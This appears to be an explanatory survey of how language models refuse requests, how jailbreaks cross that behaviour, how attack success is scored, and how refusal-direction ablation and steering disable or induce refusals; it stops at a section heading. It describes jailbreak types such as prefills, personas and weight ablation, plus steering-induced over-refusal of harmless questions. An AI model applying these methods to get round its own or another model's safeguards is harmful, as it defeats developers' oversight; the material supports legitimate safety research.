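# Refusals and jailbreaks in language models: how safety behaviour is crossed, and whether refusals form a stable region

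## What are refusals and jailbreaks, and in what sense could refusals form a region?

A chat model is a language model trained to answer users' messages. Developers also train most chat models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or malicious software. A refusal is a reply that declines the request, and compliance is a reply that does what the user asked. Partial compliance gives some of what the user wanted, often with warnings. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. A jailbreak is an input, or a change to the model itself, that makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

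Developers often describe refusal in spatial terms. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI traditionally trained the models behind ChatGPT to learn a "refusal boundary". In this picture, there is a region where the model refuses, and a jailbreak crosses its edge. Whether the picture is a good one depends on what the region is made of and how one finds its edge. A rough understanding of what happens inside the model helps answer both questions.

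### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) treats this as a chain of decisions in which the state is all the text so far and the action is the next token. The model therefore never picks a whole reply in one step, and the early words strongly affect what follows. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) describes how a model that reliably opens with an apology can fail to refuse once something forces it to begin differently.

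The software can either pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Under sampling, a model can refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply with the same prompt on the next.

Inside the model, each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for a token at a given layer is an activation, and the running vector passed from layer to layer is the residual stream. A layer has two kinds of working part. Attention heads move information between positions in the text: each head computes how relevant every earlier token is to the current one and brings in a weighted mix. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the stream, as Barez, Wu and colleagues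 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out:

activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

The last activation is therefore the starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added, and a final step turns it into next-token probabilities. Because these parts add up, researchers can ask how much each one pushed towards a refusal. They can also intervene while the model runs. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations. Ablation removes a component, or the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction, to find out what depends on it.

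Chat models also use fixed marker tokens to show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) take their measurements at these tokens because the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply.

### How safety training teaches refusal

A base model has only learned to predict text. Further training turns it into an instruct model, which behaves as an assistant, and most of its refusals come from this stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects harmful prompts, pairs each with a written refusal, and adjusts the model's weights (its learned numbers) to make each token of the refusal more probable. This takes little data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusal pairs made up about 5% of the training set and the trained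 model replied safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In the older scheme that Yuan and colleagues describe, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to "safe-completions", where the score is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. A dangerous answer scores zero however useful it is, but general guidance that stays within the rules can score well. The supervised stage of the new scheme teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, a limited safe answer, and a refusal that offers alternatives. A single boundary between refusing and complying therefore no longer describes the developer's aim.

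### Types of jailbreak

In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) formally define attacks that work through the prompt. The attacker transforms a harmful prompt P into a new prompt P′, the model replies to P′, and a judge (in practice often another model) decides whether the reply fulfils the purpose of P. The judge compares the reply with P because the attacker may have changed the wording beyond recognition. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, according to a specified judge.

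Xu and colleagues leave out forced openings and fine-tuning, because they want to study failures that arise from the model's own behaviour. With those included, the broad types are:

- Reframing presents the harmful request as something legitimate, such as research or fiction, or disguises its wording.
- Assigning a character asks the model to answer as a persona with different rules.
- Optimised text is a string that an algorithm has searched for because it makes compliance more likely, and it often reads as nonsense.
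- A forced opening fixes the first words of the reply, usually as words of agreement, and leaves the model to continue. Papers call it a prefill.
- Repeated sampling puts the same request many times and keeps any reply that complies.
- Long conversations approach the request over many turns, in small steps.
- Changes to activations or weights bypass the prompt and alter the model itself, through steering, ablation or further training.

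Published collections rarely cover all of these. *JailMeter* (2026) excludes attacks that vary the sampling or force particular tokens, because they can't be stored as prompts in a dataset. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of systems that monitor prompts for attacks, excludes prompts that an algorithm has tuned against one particular model. Attack success rates from such collections are hard to compare, and a model that does well on either may still be weak against the attacks it leaves out. These omissions matter in practice. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which covers 32 models of 3 to 235 billion parameters and 8 commercial ones, singles out services that let users set the start of the reply as a safety risk.

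### The refusal region, in four spaces

Since a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and not on the next, the natural quantity is a probability. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, write it as B(x), a number between 0 and 1 for each prompt x. In full,

B(x) = the sum of P(y | x) over all replies y that count as refusals,

where P(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens, each given the tokens before it. Nobody can list all possible replies, so in practice one samples some and counts the refusals. The refusal region is then the set of all x for which B(x) is at least some threshold τ.

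The choice of τ matters when a prompt can be sent repeatedly. A prompt with B(x) = 0.99 is inside the region for τ = 0.95, but someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one reply that is not a refusal, if the attempts are independent. Many experiments, including those by Arditi and colleagues, use greedy decoding, which gives the same reply each time. B(x) can then only be 0 or 1, so some of the sharpness of the region's edge comes from the method of measurement.

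"Region" can refer to four different spaces, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean.

The space of outputs must be defined first, because B(x) depends on which replies count as refusals. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) grades replies on a four-level scale from full refusal to full compliance, then splits the scale in the middle. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) sorts replies into refusal, deflection (a change of subject or framing) and neither. In one of its experiments on Gemma-2-9B-IT, which used only 20 harmful prompts, an ablation reduced refusals from 100% to 75%, with 15% deflections and 10% neither. If deflections counted as refusals, the refusal rate after the ablation would be 90%.

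In the space of prompts, the region is the set defined by B(x) above. Prompts are discrete, so they have no built-in measure of closeness, and a researcher has to choose one, such as similarity of meaning or the number of words changed.

In activation space, the refusal region is the set of internal vectors that lead to a refusal. Chen and colleagues learn a related region with flat sides, called a "safety polytope". *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) writes it as the set of vectors z that satisfy φₖ·z ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K, where each inequality defines one side. On Llama2-7B, the polytope classified 91.2% of test examples correctly, against 97.3% for an ordinary neural classifier with as many parameters, so flat sides seem to be a decent but imperfect approximation. The polytope is also broader than a refusal region because it encloses safe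 text, including helpful answers to harmless questions.

In weight space, the prompts stay fixed and the model's weights change. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) introduced the safety basin, the area around a trained model's weights where the model still refuses harmful requests. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define it formally in *AsFT*. They pick two random directions and move the weights a distance α along one and β along the other. The basin is the set of pairs (α, β), up to a stated maximum, for which the attack success rate stays below a threshold.

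A result in one of these spaces does not automatically hold in another. Steering can produce activations that no prompt would, so refusals might persist when a prompt is reworded but fail under steering.

### The refusal boundary

The refusal boundary is the edge of the region, where a small change turns refusal into compliance. López-Ávila and colleagues represent this boundary with pairs of prompts that share a topic and differ only in intent. Within a topic such as politics, they separate the harmful requests that a given deployment should refuse, such as those for targeted manipulation, from the requests it should answer.

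Such pairs mark where the boundary should be, but a model's actual boundary has to be measured. One version of Qwen3-8B, trained to refuse political manipulation, refused 91.9% of the harmful prompts in these pairs, but also 32.9% of the harmless ones. Its refusal region included many prompts it should have answered, an error that training on such pairs is meant to correct.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of a different problem, in which refusal depends on the tone of a request. They asked OpenAI's o3 model two versions of a question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. Both asked for the same information, but one sounded slightly more malicious. The model refused that one outright and answered the other in full, although any danger would come from the information in the answer.

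### What "stable" means

A usable definition of a stable refusal has to specify a kind of change and a maximum size. The refusal at x is then stable if B stays at or above τ for all changes of that kind up to that size.

One obvious way to change a prompt is to paraphrase it, which should not change whether the model refuses. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built about 10,000 harmless prompts in clusters of close paraphrases and looked for cases where a model accepted one wording and rejected another. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B had almost the same overall rate of wrongful refusals, 4.65% and 4.66%, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals counted as severe contradictions of nearby accepted prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The contradiction score also depends on how differently the model processes the two wordings, so it is not a plain count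 of changed decisions.

A random change to activations or weights has to be much larger than a chosen one to cross a boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) calculates the difference. If a point is at distance r from the boundary, a change aimed straight at the boundary needs length r. A random direction in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length pointing towards the boundary, so a random change needs a length of about r√d. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical width for a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, that is 64 times as far. If an attacker can choose freely within a random 1% of the dimensions, the factor falls to 10.

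The result assumes that the boundary is fairly flat near the point, and Fawzi and colleagues tested it on image classifiers, so it only suggests what to expect for refusals. Still, it means that surviving random noise is weak evidence of surviving an attack. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that standard safety training can also fail under untargeted changes, including noise in the weights or activations, and quantization, the routine rounding of weights to save memory.

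### Reading a property and causing a behaviour

Much of the evidence about refusal inside models comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property, such as whether a prompt is harmful, from a model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the property, or that the information may have no effect on later layers.

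Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 pairs of base and instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Probes could already tell harmful from harmless prompts in the base models. After safety training, the probes did no better on the whole, but in all 18 pairs the MLPs pushed more strongly towards refusal words on harmful prompts.

To show that something causes a behaviour, one has to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran this kind of test on a probe that reads truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into thousands of small features, then listed the features the probe relied on most and the features that most affected the model's true-or-false answer. Removing features that were on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing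 features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

Interventions can mislead. An ablation may leave behaviour unchanged because the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, and one that does change behaviour may have disturbed several things at once. Arditi and colleagues stopped 13 open chat models from refusing by removing one "refusal direction" from their activations. This is strong evidence that the direction matters, but it doesn't show what else is involved.

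A surface in activation space that separates harmful from harmless prompts should be called a refusal boundary only if pushing an activation across it changes the reply. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on their polytope. They moved activations back inside it while Llama2-7B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2-1.5B were generating replies, and attacks succeeded less often.

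## Do refusals and jailbroken answers form two distinct kinds of output?

If a model's replies fell into two clearly separate groups, the rule for deciding which replies count towards the refusal probability B(x) would hardly matter. Replies to direct requests come fairly close to this. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and had GPT-5.5 sort the 3,200 replies. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partly in 4%. In 77% they did not deliver what the user asked for, and in the other 2% a safety filter blocked the request.

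GPT-5.5 labelled each reply as compliance or non-compliance based on whether it provided what the user requested. A reply that opens with a refusal but then gives the instructions counts as compliance. Non-compliance includes replies that begin with an offer of help but contain something harmless instead, and replies that contain only a clarifying question. The model's labels matched human labels on 95 of 100 test replies.

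The results varied widely by model and topic. Llama 3.1 8B complied at least partly with 8% of the prompts, and Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode with 38%. The models withheld what the user wanted in 95% of cases involving violent crime, but in only 47% of cases involving specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions.

### How refusals are worded

In 70% of the non-compliant replies, the model said it was declining because the request was harmful, wrong or illegal. It gave no reason in 23%, cited its rules in 6% and claimed to lack the ability in 1%. More than half of these replies offered help with something else, and 39% supplied a safe alternative, such as general guidance. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. A test that relies on apologies to detect refusals would therefore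 miss most of the newer ones.

A single model's refusals can be much more uniform. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under greedy decoding began with the same few words. They then took harmful prompts that the model had refused and sampled replies at higher temperatures, which make improbable tokens more likely. Between temperature 1 and temperature 2, the share of replies with a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, mostly because more refusals were worded differently. The share of coherent replies that did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%.

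Refusals that begin like compliance are rare. Howard and colleagues found 31 among 8,512 refusals from seven open models in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 27 billion parameters. In 29 of the 31, the model declined before giving any of the requested content. The replies stopped at 128 tokens, so the count misses any in which the model would have started refusing after that point.

### Steering the wording of a refusal

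If a refusal's wording can change while the decision to refuse stays the same, the two may have partly separate causes inside the model. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova test this in Gemma-2-9B-IT, using the fact that it refuses different requests in different registers, or styles of language. It tends to refuse harmful requests by talking about harm, and requests to reveal its instructions by talking about itself as a language model.

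They first computed a refusal direction at layer 20 of 42, using ten harmful and ten harmless prompts. They then added this direction at several strengths while the model responded to ten requests to reveal its instructions. The model already refused these requests, so any change would be in the wording. They measured it by counting matches with a fixed list of safety-related words and phrases.

The replies contained 2.55 matches per 100 tokens without steering and 10.37 at the highest steering strength. Steering in a random direction by the same amount gave between 1.13 and 2.16, so the effect depends on the direction of steering and not just its size. The refusal rate stayed above 0.80 and the text remained coherent.

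The reverse experiment had a weaker effect. Khindkar and Povarova took the direction that separates questions about the model from harmless prompts and added it to harmful prompts. The model's talk about itself rose from 0.21 to 2.75 matches per 100 tokens. The harmful-prompt direction therefore seems to encode more of the vocabulary of refusal than the direction for questions about the model.

These are small samples from one model family, although the main effect also appeared in Gemma-2-2B-IT, where it was smaller. The list of safety vocabulary includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase comes from refusals becoming more formulaic. The broader result still fits earlier work by Joad and colleagues (2026), who found differences in style between directions for eleven categories of refusal.

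Steering can also make the model refuse harmless questions, and the style of the refusals again depends on which features the experimenters steer. When they set 250 features linked to harmful prompts to high values, Gemma-2-9B-IT refused 8 of 50 ordinary questions. In one reply it called learning a language "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Steering features linked to questions about the model produced 7 refusals, mostly phrased as statements about being a language model. Steering random features produced none in 150 attempts.

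Deflections again make refusals hard to count. Removing the features linked to questions about the model turned many of its formal refusals of such questions into deflections. A classifier that looks for typical refusal phrases measured a drop in refusals from 100% to 35%, but a language model that rated the replies' compliance from 0 to 5 found an increase of only 0.20, which could be chance.

### How scoring rules draw the line

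Attack success rates have the same problem. Suppose an attacker sends 100 harmful requests and gets 80 refusals, 14 partial answers and 6 full answers. If only full answers count as successes, the attack success rate is 6%. If partial answers count too, it is 20%. A graded rule that scores a full answer 1, a partial answer 0.4 and a refusal 0 gives an average of 11.6%.

Keyword matching, the simplest rule in use, searches a response for refusal phrases and counts the jailbreak as successful if it finds none. Other researchers train a classifier on human judgements or give a language model written instructions for scoring responses.

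Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wrote such instructions because many reported jailbreaks turned out to be empty: the model did not refuse, but its reply was useless. An earlier paper had reported 43% success against GPT-4 with requests translated into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, most of the replies were vacuous or incoherent. Their scoring rule is

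score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Specificity and convincingness are each marked from 1 to 5, then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A non-refusing reply with 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does a non-refusing reply with the lowest mark for both qualities.

To test the rule, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 replies, produced with 17 kinds of jailbreak. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored the replies 0.48 too high on average, and StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 too high. Keyword matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

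The choice of scoring rule still changes results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 harmful requests per model, and scored the attacks in three ways. The table gives the success rates for three of the attacks and the average for all eight.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT instructions |
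|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation is the best of the eight attacks under the first two rules and the worst under the third. Of the 50 Vicuna replies that Nguyen and colleagues read, 31 only translated the request back into English, which helps explain the difference. No rule is the strictest for every attack, since the classifier is stricter than Qwen3-30B on nested fiction but much more lenient on translation. Nguyen and colleagues did not systematically check Qwen3-30B's scores against human labels, so its figures can't be taken as the true rates either.

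The number of attempts also affects the reported success rate, because most papers count a request as a success if any reply to it succeeds. On Vicuna-7B, an attack that rewrites the prompt beat nested fiction by 64% to 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues gave nested fiction five replies per request instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, nested fiction won by 66% to 16%.

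### How good jailbroken answers are

A reply can satisfy a strict judge and still be wrong. Few judges have the expertise to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this difficulty by making models refuse questions with known answers. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, attacked these models and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy that an attack costs:

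jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under attack) / original accuracy

The original accuracy is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse the topic, and the accuracy under attack covers only the questions it answered. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%.

The jailbreak tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, varied widely between attacks. Attacks that use a second model to keep rewriting the prompt reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%. Further training that removed the refusals reduced it very little, as did filling the prompt with examples of compliance. The models had therefore kept the ability to answer, and the attacks themselves caused the losses. Attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes, so the success rate is a poor measure of answer quality.

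Nikolić and colleagues also tested refusals that came from a model's own safety training. They reworded mathematics problems to mention harmful topics until Claude 3.5 Haiku refused them. Two of the attacks then got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. Strange wording alone does not explain the loss, because the baseline was the same problems reworded around harmless but equally odd subjects, such as unicorns.

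More capable Claude models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost only 7.7%. At that setting, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. It lost only 2% of its accuracy under one jailbreak that adds optimised text to the prompt.

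An earlier study by Nikolić and colleagues found no such advantage for larger Llama models. The choice of attacks may explain part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues put the question in a cipher in 19 of their 28 jailbreaks, and weaker models often failed to decode it. None of the eight attacks in the earlier study used a cipher.

The loss also seems to depend on the task. It averaged 21.8% across the Claude models on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusal training lost 40%. All the main tests used harmless questions, and Zhu and colleagues assume that harmful ones would give similar results. They conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

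### Judging the output instead of the request

Some replies between refusal and compliance are what a developer wants, because they help the user and leave out the dangerous part. Training that rewards only correct refusals does not encourage such replies. OpenAI's safe-completion training (Yuan et al.) does, because it multiplies a reply's safety score by its helpfulness score. A reply can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or, when that would be unsafe, by offering explanations or useful alternatives.

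Suppose a full answer to a dangerous request scores 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, a bare refusal scores 1 and 0.1, and a refusal with a good alternative scores 1 and 0.6. The rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model does best by refusing and offering a good alternative.

Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, which differed only in that one had newer safety training. On openly malicious prompts, the two were about equally safe, but the new version's safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. On prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, the new version was safer. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, although its unsafe replies were generally less harmful.

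The unsafe replies of OpenAI's released models also became milder. On prompts related to biological weapons and similar risks, 42.7% of the unsafe replies from o3, which had the older refusal training, carried a moderate or high risk of harm. For GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, the figure was 14.7%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may not account for the whole improvement.

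With this kind of training, the important distinction is between safe and unsafe content rather than between refusing and complying. A reply that declines a request can still reveal something dangerous in the alternative it offers, and a general answer can safely comply with part of the request. OpenAI's policy still requires a refusal when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

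Other researchers try to improve refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, steers the model while it runs so that it adds explanations and constructive alternatives to its refusals.

B(x) can therefore fall without any loss of safety. A model that replaces bare refusals with safe general answers refuses less often, so counting every non-refusal as a successful jailbreak will produce a higher jailbreak count. Experiments on models with this training need to report separately whether the model declined and whether its reply contained anything harmful.

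## Is refusal controlled by a single direction in the model's activations?

In many open chat models, researchers can switch refusals of harmful requests on and off by changing activations along one direction. It is less clear what this reveals about how the model decides. If the decision depended on that direction alone, the refusal region in activation space would contain every activation that extends far enough along the direction, and its boundary would be flat. Since 2024, however, researchers have found other directions that control refusal, and kinds of refusal that the original direction does not control.

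### The refusal direction

The idea comes from Arditi and colleagues, who studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted one average from the other:

d = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

This is the difference-in-means vector d. Its length |d| is the distance between the two averages, and r = d/|d| is the same vector scaled to length 1. The dot product h·r measures how far an activation h extends along r, and is calculated by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results.

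The calculation gives a different vector for each layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues tested these candidates on further prompts and chose, for each model, the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else. They describe the result as an "existence proof", meaning that it shows a direction with these effects exists, but not that every difference in means would have them.

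They tested the chosen direction in two ways. The first was ablation, or removal:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

They did this at every layer and token, so that no later layer could write the direction back in. The second was addition, by an amount a:

h′ = h + a·r

Here they intervened at a single layer, with a = |d|, which moves the average harmless activation to the average harmful one.

The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions without intervention, but far fewer after the direction was removed. A separate classifier also rated more of their answers unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

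Removing the direction changed other abilities little. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 79.9% before. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 61.8% to 59.5%, and the other models' scores also fell. Some TruthfulQA questions concern stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

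### Necessary and sufficient

A small example shows what the two tests measure. Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, that r = (1, 0), and that the model refuses when the first coordinate exceeds 2. A harmful prompt produces h = (3, 4). Then h·r = 3, so the model refuses. Removing r gives

(3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4)

and the model complies. Now take a harmless prompt with activation (1, 4), which the model would answer. Adding 2r gives (3, 4), and it refuses. Removing a different direction, (0, 1), from the original activation gives (3, 0), which has no effect on the decision.

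Removing the component along r from the model's activations tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal. If the model stops refusing, it needed that component. Adding r tests whether the direction is sufficient, since the model then refuses even harmless prompts.

One test can succeed without the other. Suppose the model also refuses whenever the second coordinate exceeds 5. Adding r still causes refusals, but removing it changes an activation of (3, 6) to (0, 6) and the model still refuses, so the direction is sufficient for refusal but not necessary.

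Both findings also depend on the test conditions. Arditi and colleagues made the removal permanent by editing the models' weights, which has the same effect, and sent the models 159 harmful requests. Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of them when it had no system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. With its default system prompt, it did so for only 4.4%, so it can keep most of its refusals without this direction. Qwen 72B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of the requests without a system prompt and 78.0% with its default one.

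### Cones of refusal directions

A model may have more than one direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step until adding and removing it had the desired effects, instead of averaging activations. They also penalised changes to the model's answers to harmless prompts.

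The learned directions had fewer side effects than the difference-in-means direction. Removing the difference-in-means direction from Gemma 2 9B reduced its TruthfulQA score from 61.1% to 52.8%, while removing the learned direction reduced it to 56.7%. The difference-in-means direction therefore seems to include information that has little to do with refusing.

They then looked for whole sets of such directions, in the form of cones. Take N perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N, each of length 1. The cone contains every combination

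λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

In two dimensions a cone is a quarter of the plane, and in three it is an eighth of space. It excludes combinations with negative weights because those would push against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues trained the cones so that every direction inside would control refusal, then tested 256 random directions from each.

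They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. This decline was smaller in larger models. Activations have 5,120 coordinates in Qwen 2.5 14B and 1,536 in the 1.5B version, so the larger model may have more room for separate directions.

A cone does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. In the two-dimensional example, the model could instead refuse whenever the sum of the coordinates exceeds 5. The activation (3, 4) has a sum of 7. Removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), with a sum of 4, and removing (0, 1) leaves (3, 0), with a sum of 3. Either removal stops the refusal, and so does removing any direction between them. This model therefore has a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions, even though it compares only one number with one threshold.

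### When perpendicular directions affect each other

It might seem that two perpendicular directions must at least act independently. If r and v are perpendicular, then r·v = 0, and removing v leaves the extent along r unchanged:

(h − (h·v)v)·r = h·r − (h·v)(v·r) = h·r

This holds only at the point of removal. Later layers apply nonlinear calculations to the changed activation, so the change can spread to r. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this with a learned direction perpendicular to the difference in means. They removed one of the two directions while the model read 128 harmful instructions, and measured how strongly its activations still expressed the other. In Gemma 2 2B, removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

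They therefore proposed a stricter condition called representational independence. It uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one does not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer studied.

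Wollschläger and colleagues trained several directions to approximately meet this condition, and removing any of them stopped more refusals than removing a random direction did. Each new direction was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together had a larger effect, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference in means. Prompts can also suppress at least one of these directions, and optimised text that did so succeeded as a jailbreak 36% of the time.

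They conclude that refusal has several independent mechanisms. The experiments show several separate ways to control refusal, but those could still feed into one decision. In the example with the sum, the two coordinates can vary independently, and removing both lowers the sum more than removing one. The training method may also have favoured similar mechanisms, because all the directions were trained on the same target replies.

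*SOM Directions Are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2026) also found that removing several directions suppresses refusal more effectively than removing one.

### Different kinds of refusal

Most of these experiments concern refusals of harmful requests, but models also decline requests that are unclear or beyond their abilities. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven categories of refusal. Six involve safety or content rules, such as hate speech, crime and professional advice. Two involve the model's limits, such as requests for media it can't produce and questions that treat it as a person. Two involve incomplete or ambiguous requests, and the last comes from a test of over-refusal.

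In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine between the directions for two categories was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were close, at 0.92, while those for general safety and incomplete requests were nearly perpendicular, at 0.13. Two directions computed from different prompts in the same category had an average cosine of more than 0.97, so sampling noise doesn't explain these differences. Topic doesn't explain them well either, because each category covered many subjects.

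Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are still much more similar than random directions, which are almost perpendicular in thousands of dimensions. But part of the similarity may come from the method. Ten of the eleven directions were computed by subtracting an average over the same pool of harmless prompts, which would make them somewhat alike even if the refusals had nothing in common.

Joad and colleagues then steered Gemma-2-9B-IT along each direction, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts chosen so that the model refused half of each set before steering. At the highest steering strength, the model refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they used. They compare steering along any of these directions to turning a single control knob.

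The comparison is less exact than these figures suggest, because refusal rates can't differ much when a model refuses almost everything. At 60% of that strength, the crime direction made Gemma refuse every harmful and harmless prompt, but the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 94% of the harmful prompts and only 47% of the harmless ones. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the curves differ at moderate strengths. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the direction for incomplete requests hardly changed the refusal rates even at full strength.

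By contrast, removing one direction derived from safety prompts almost eliminated Gemma's refusals in most of the safety categories, but 34% to 45% of refusals remained for incomplete and ambiguous requests, unsupported tasks and questions that treat the model as a person. Some refusals in these categories must therefore depend on something other than that direction.

Joad and colleagues also removed the category directions one at a time and counted how many of Gemma's refusals stopped across all eleven categories. The table compares this with the effect of adding the same directions.

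| Category used to compute the direction | Harmless prompts refused after addition (50% before) | Refusals that stopped after removal |
|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100% | 1.8% |
| Crime | 100% | 14.1% |
| Hate speech | 100% | 0.4% |
| Unsupported tasks | 97% | 3.1% |
| Incomplete requests | 94% | 0.0% |

Each of these directions is sufficient to cause refusals but almost never necessary for them. An experiment that only added the directions would have made each one appear to control refusal on its own.

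The effect of removing a direction also depended heavily on the prompts used to compute it. Removing the general safety direction in the table stopped 1.8% of refusals, but removing a direction computed from another selection of 32 harmful prompts from the same dataset stopped 75.8%. Removing directions computed from a mixture of categories stopped between 43% and 79% on average, depending on how Joad and colleagues chose the mixture. If removing one direction fails to stop refusals, that is therefore weak evidence that no single direction would work.

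### Comparing refusals on matched prompts

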